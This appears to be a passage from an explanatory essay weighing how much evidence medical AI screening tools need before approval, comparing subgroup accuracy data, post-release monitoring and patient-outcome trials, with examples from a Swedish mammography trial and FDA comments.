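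Requiring evidence for each group delays the use of AI, and the delay grows quickly if each result has to be precise, since even a comparison of two groups can take 140 cases in each. In Sweden, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. At those rates, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers if AI were delayed by a year. The harm would be smaller than that, because later rounds would find many of these cancers and some would never cause illness. A strict rule could also lead companies to exclude small groups from the label instead of studying them.

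Others would approve a tool on good overall evidence and rely on local testing and monitoring. They stress that accuracy has to last after release, and that no study done beforehand can include next year's scanner or a particular hospital's patients. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA has noted that retrospective tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing clinical conditions. Ordinary use also brings in patients from rare groups faster than any trial could recruit them, so monitoring may be the only way to learn about some groups, provided hospitals pool their counts.

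Under this approach, patients bear the harm until someone detects it. In the invented hospital, the tool would miss pneumonia in about five more people over 80 during the seven months before the drop became clear, and in more people across all the hospitals using it. If nobody counted misses by age, they would continue for years. Local testing also takes staff whom a university hospital can spare and a rural clinic often can't, so the patients least like those in the original study may have the least protection.

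A third view is that a tool should be judged by how patients fare with it compared with present care, not by its accuracy. A trial that compares patient outcomes tests the software, the doctors' reactions and the follow-up care together. Its results can justify using a tool with unequal accuracy if every group is better off, or rejecting an accurate tool that changes nothing for patients. The Swedish trial shows that such evidence can be gathered on a large scale.

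Such evidence also takes years to gather. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of the software, which newer versions may since have replaced. Even with 106,000 women, the researchers could not measure interval cancers precisely in small groups, so a trial can show an average benefit and still miss harm to a few patients.

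The evidence required before approval should depend mainly on what the tool replaces. Every manufacturer can publish counts by age, sex, body size and number of findings from its existing data, with wide confidence intervals where groups are small. If two radiologists will still read every image, a company could reasonably release the tool based on these counts, as long as it collects results by group from the hospitals using it. If the tool replaces a reader or decides alone, a trial should first compare it with current care, because fewer people, or none, will be left to notice its mistakes.
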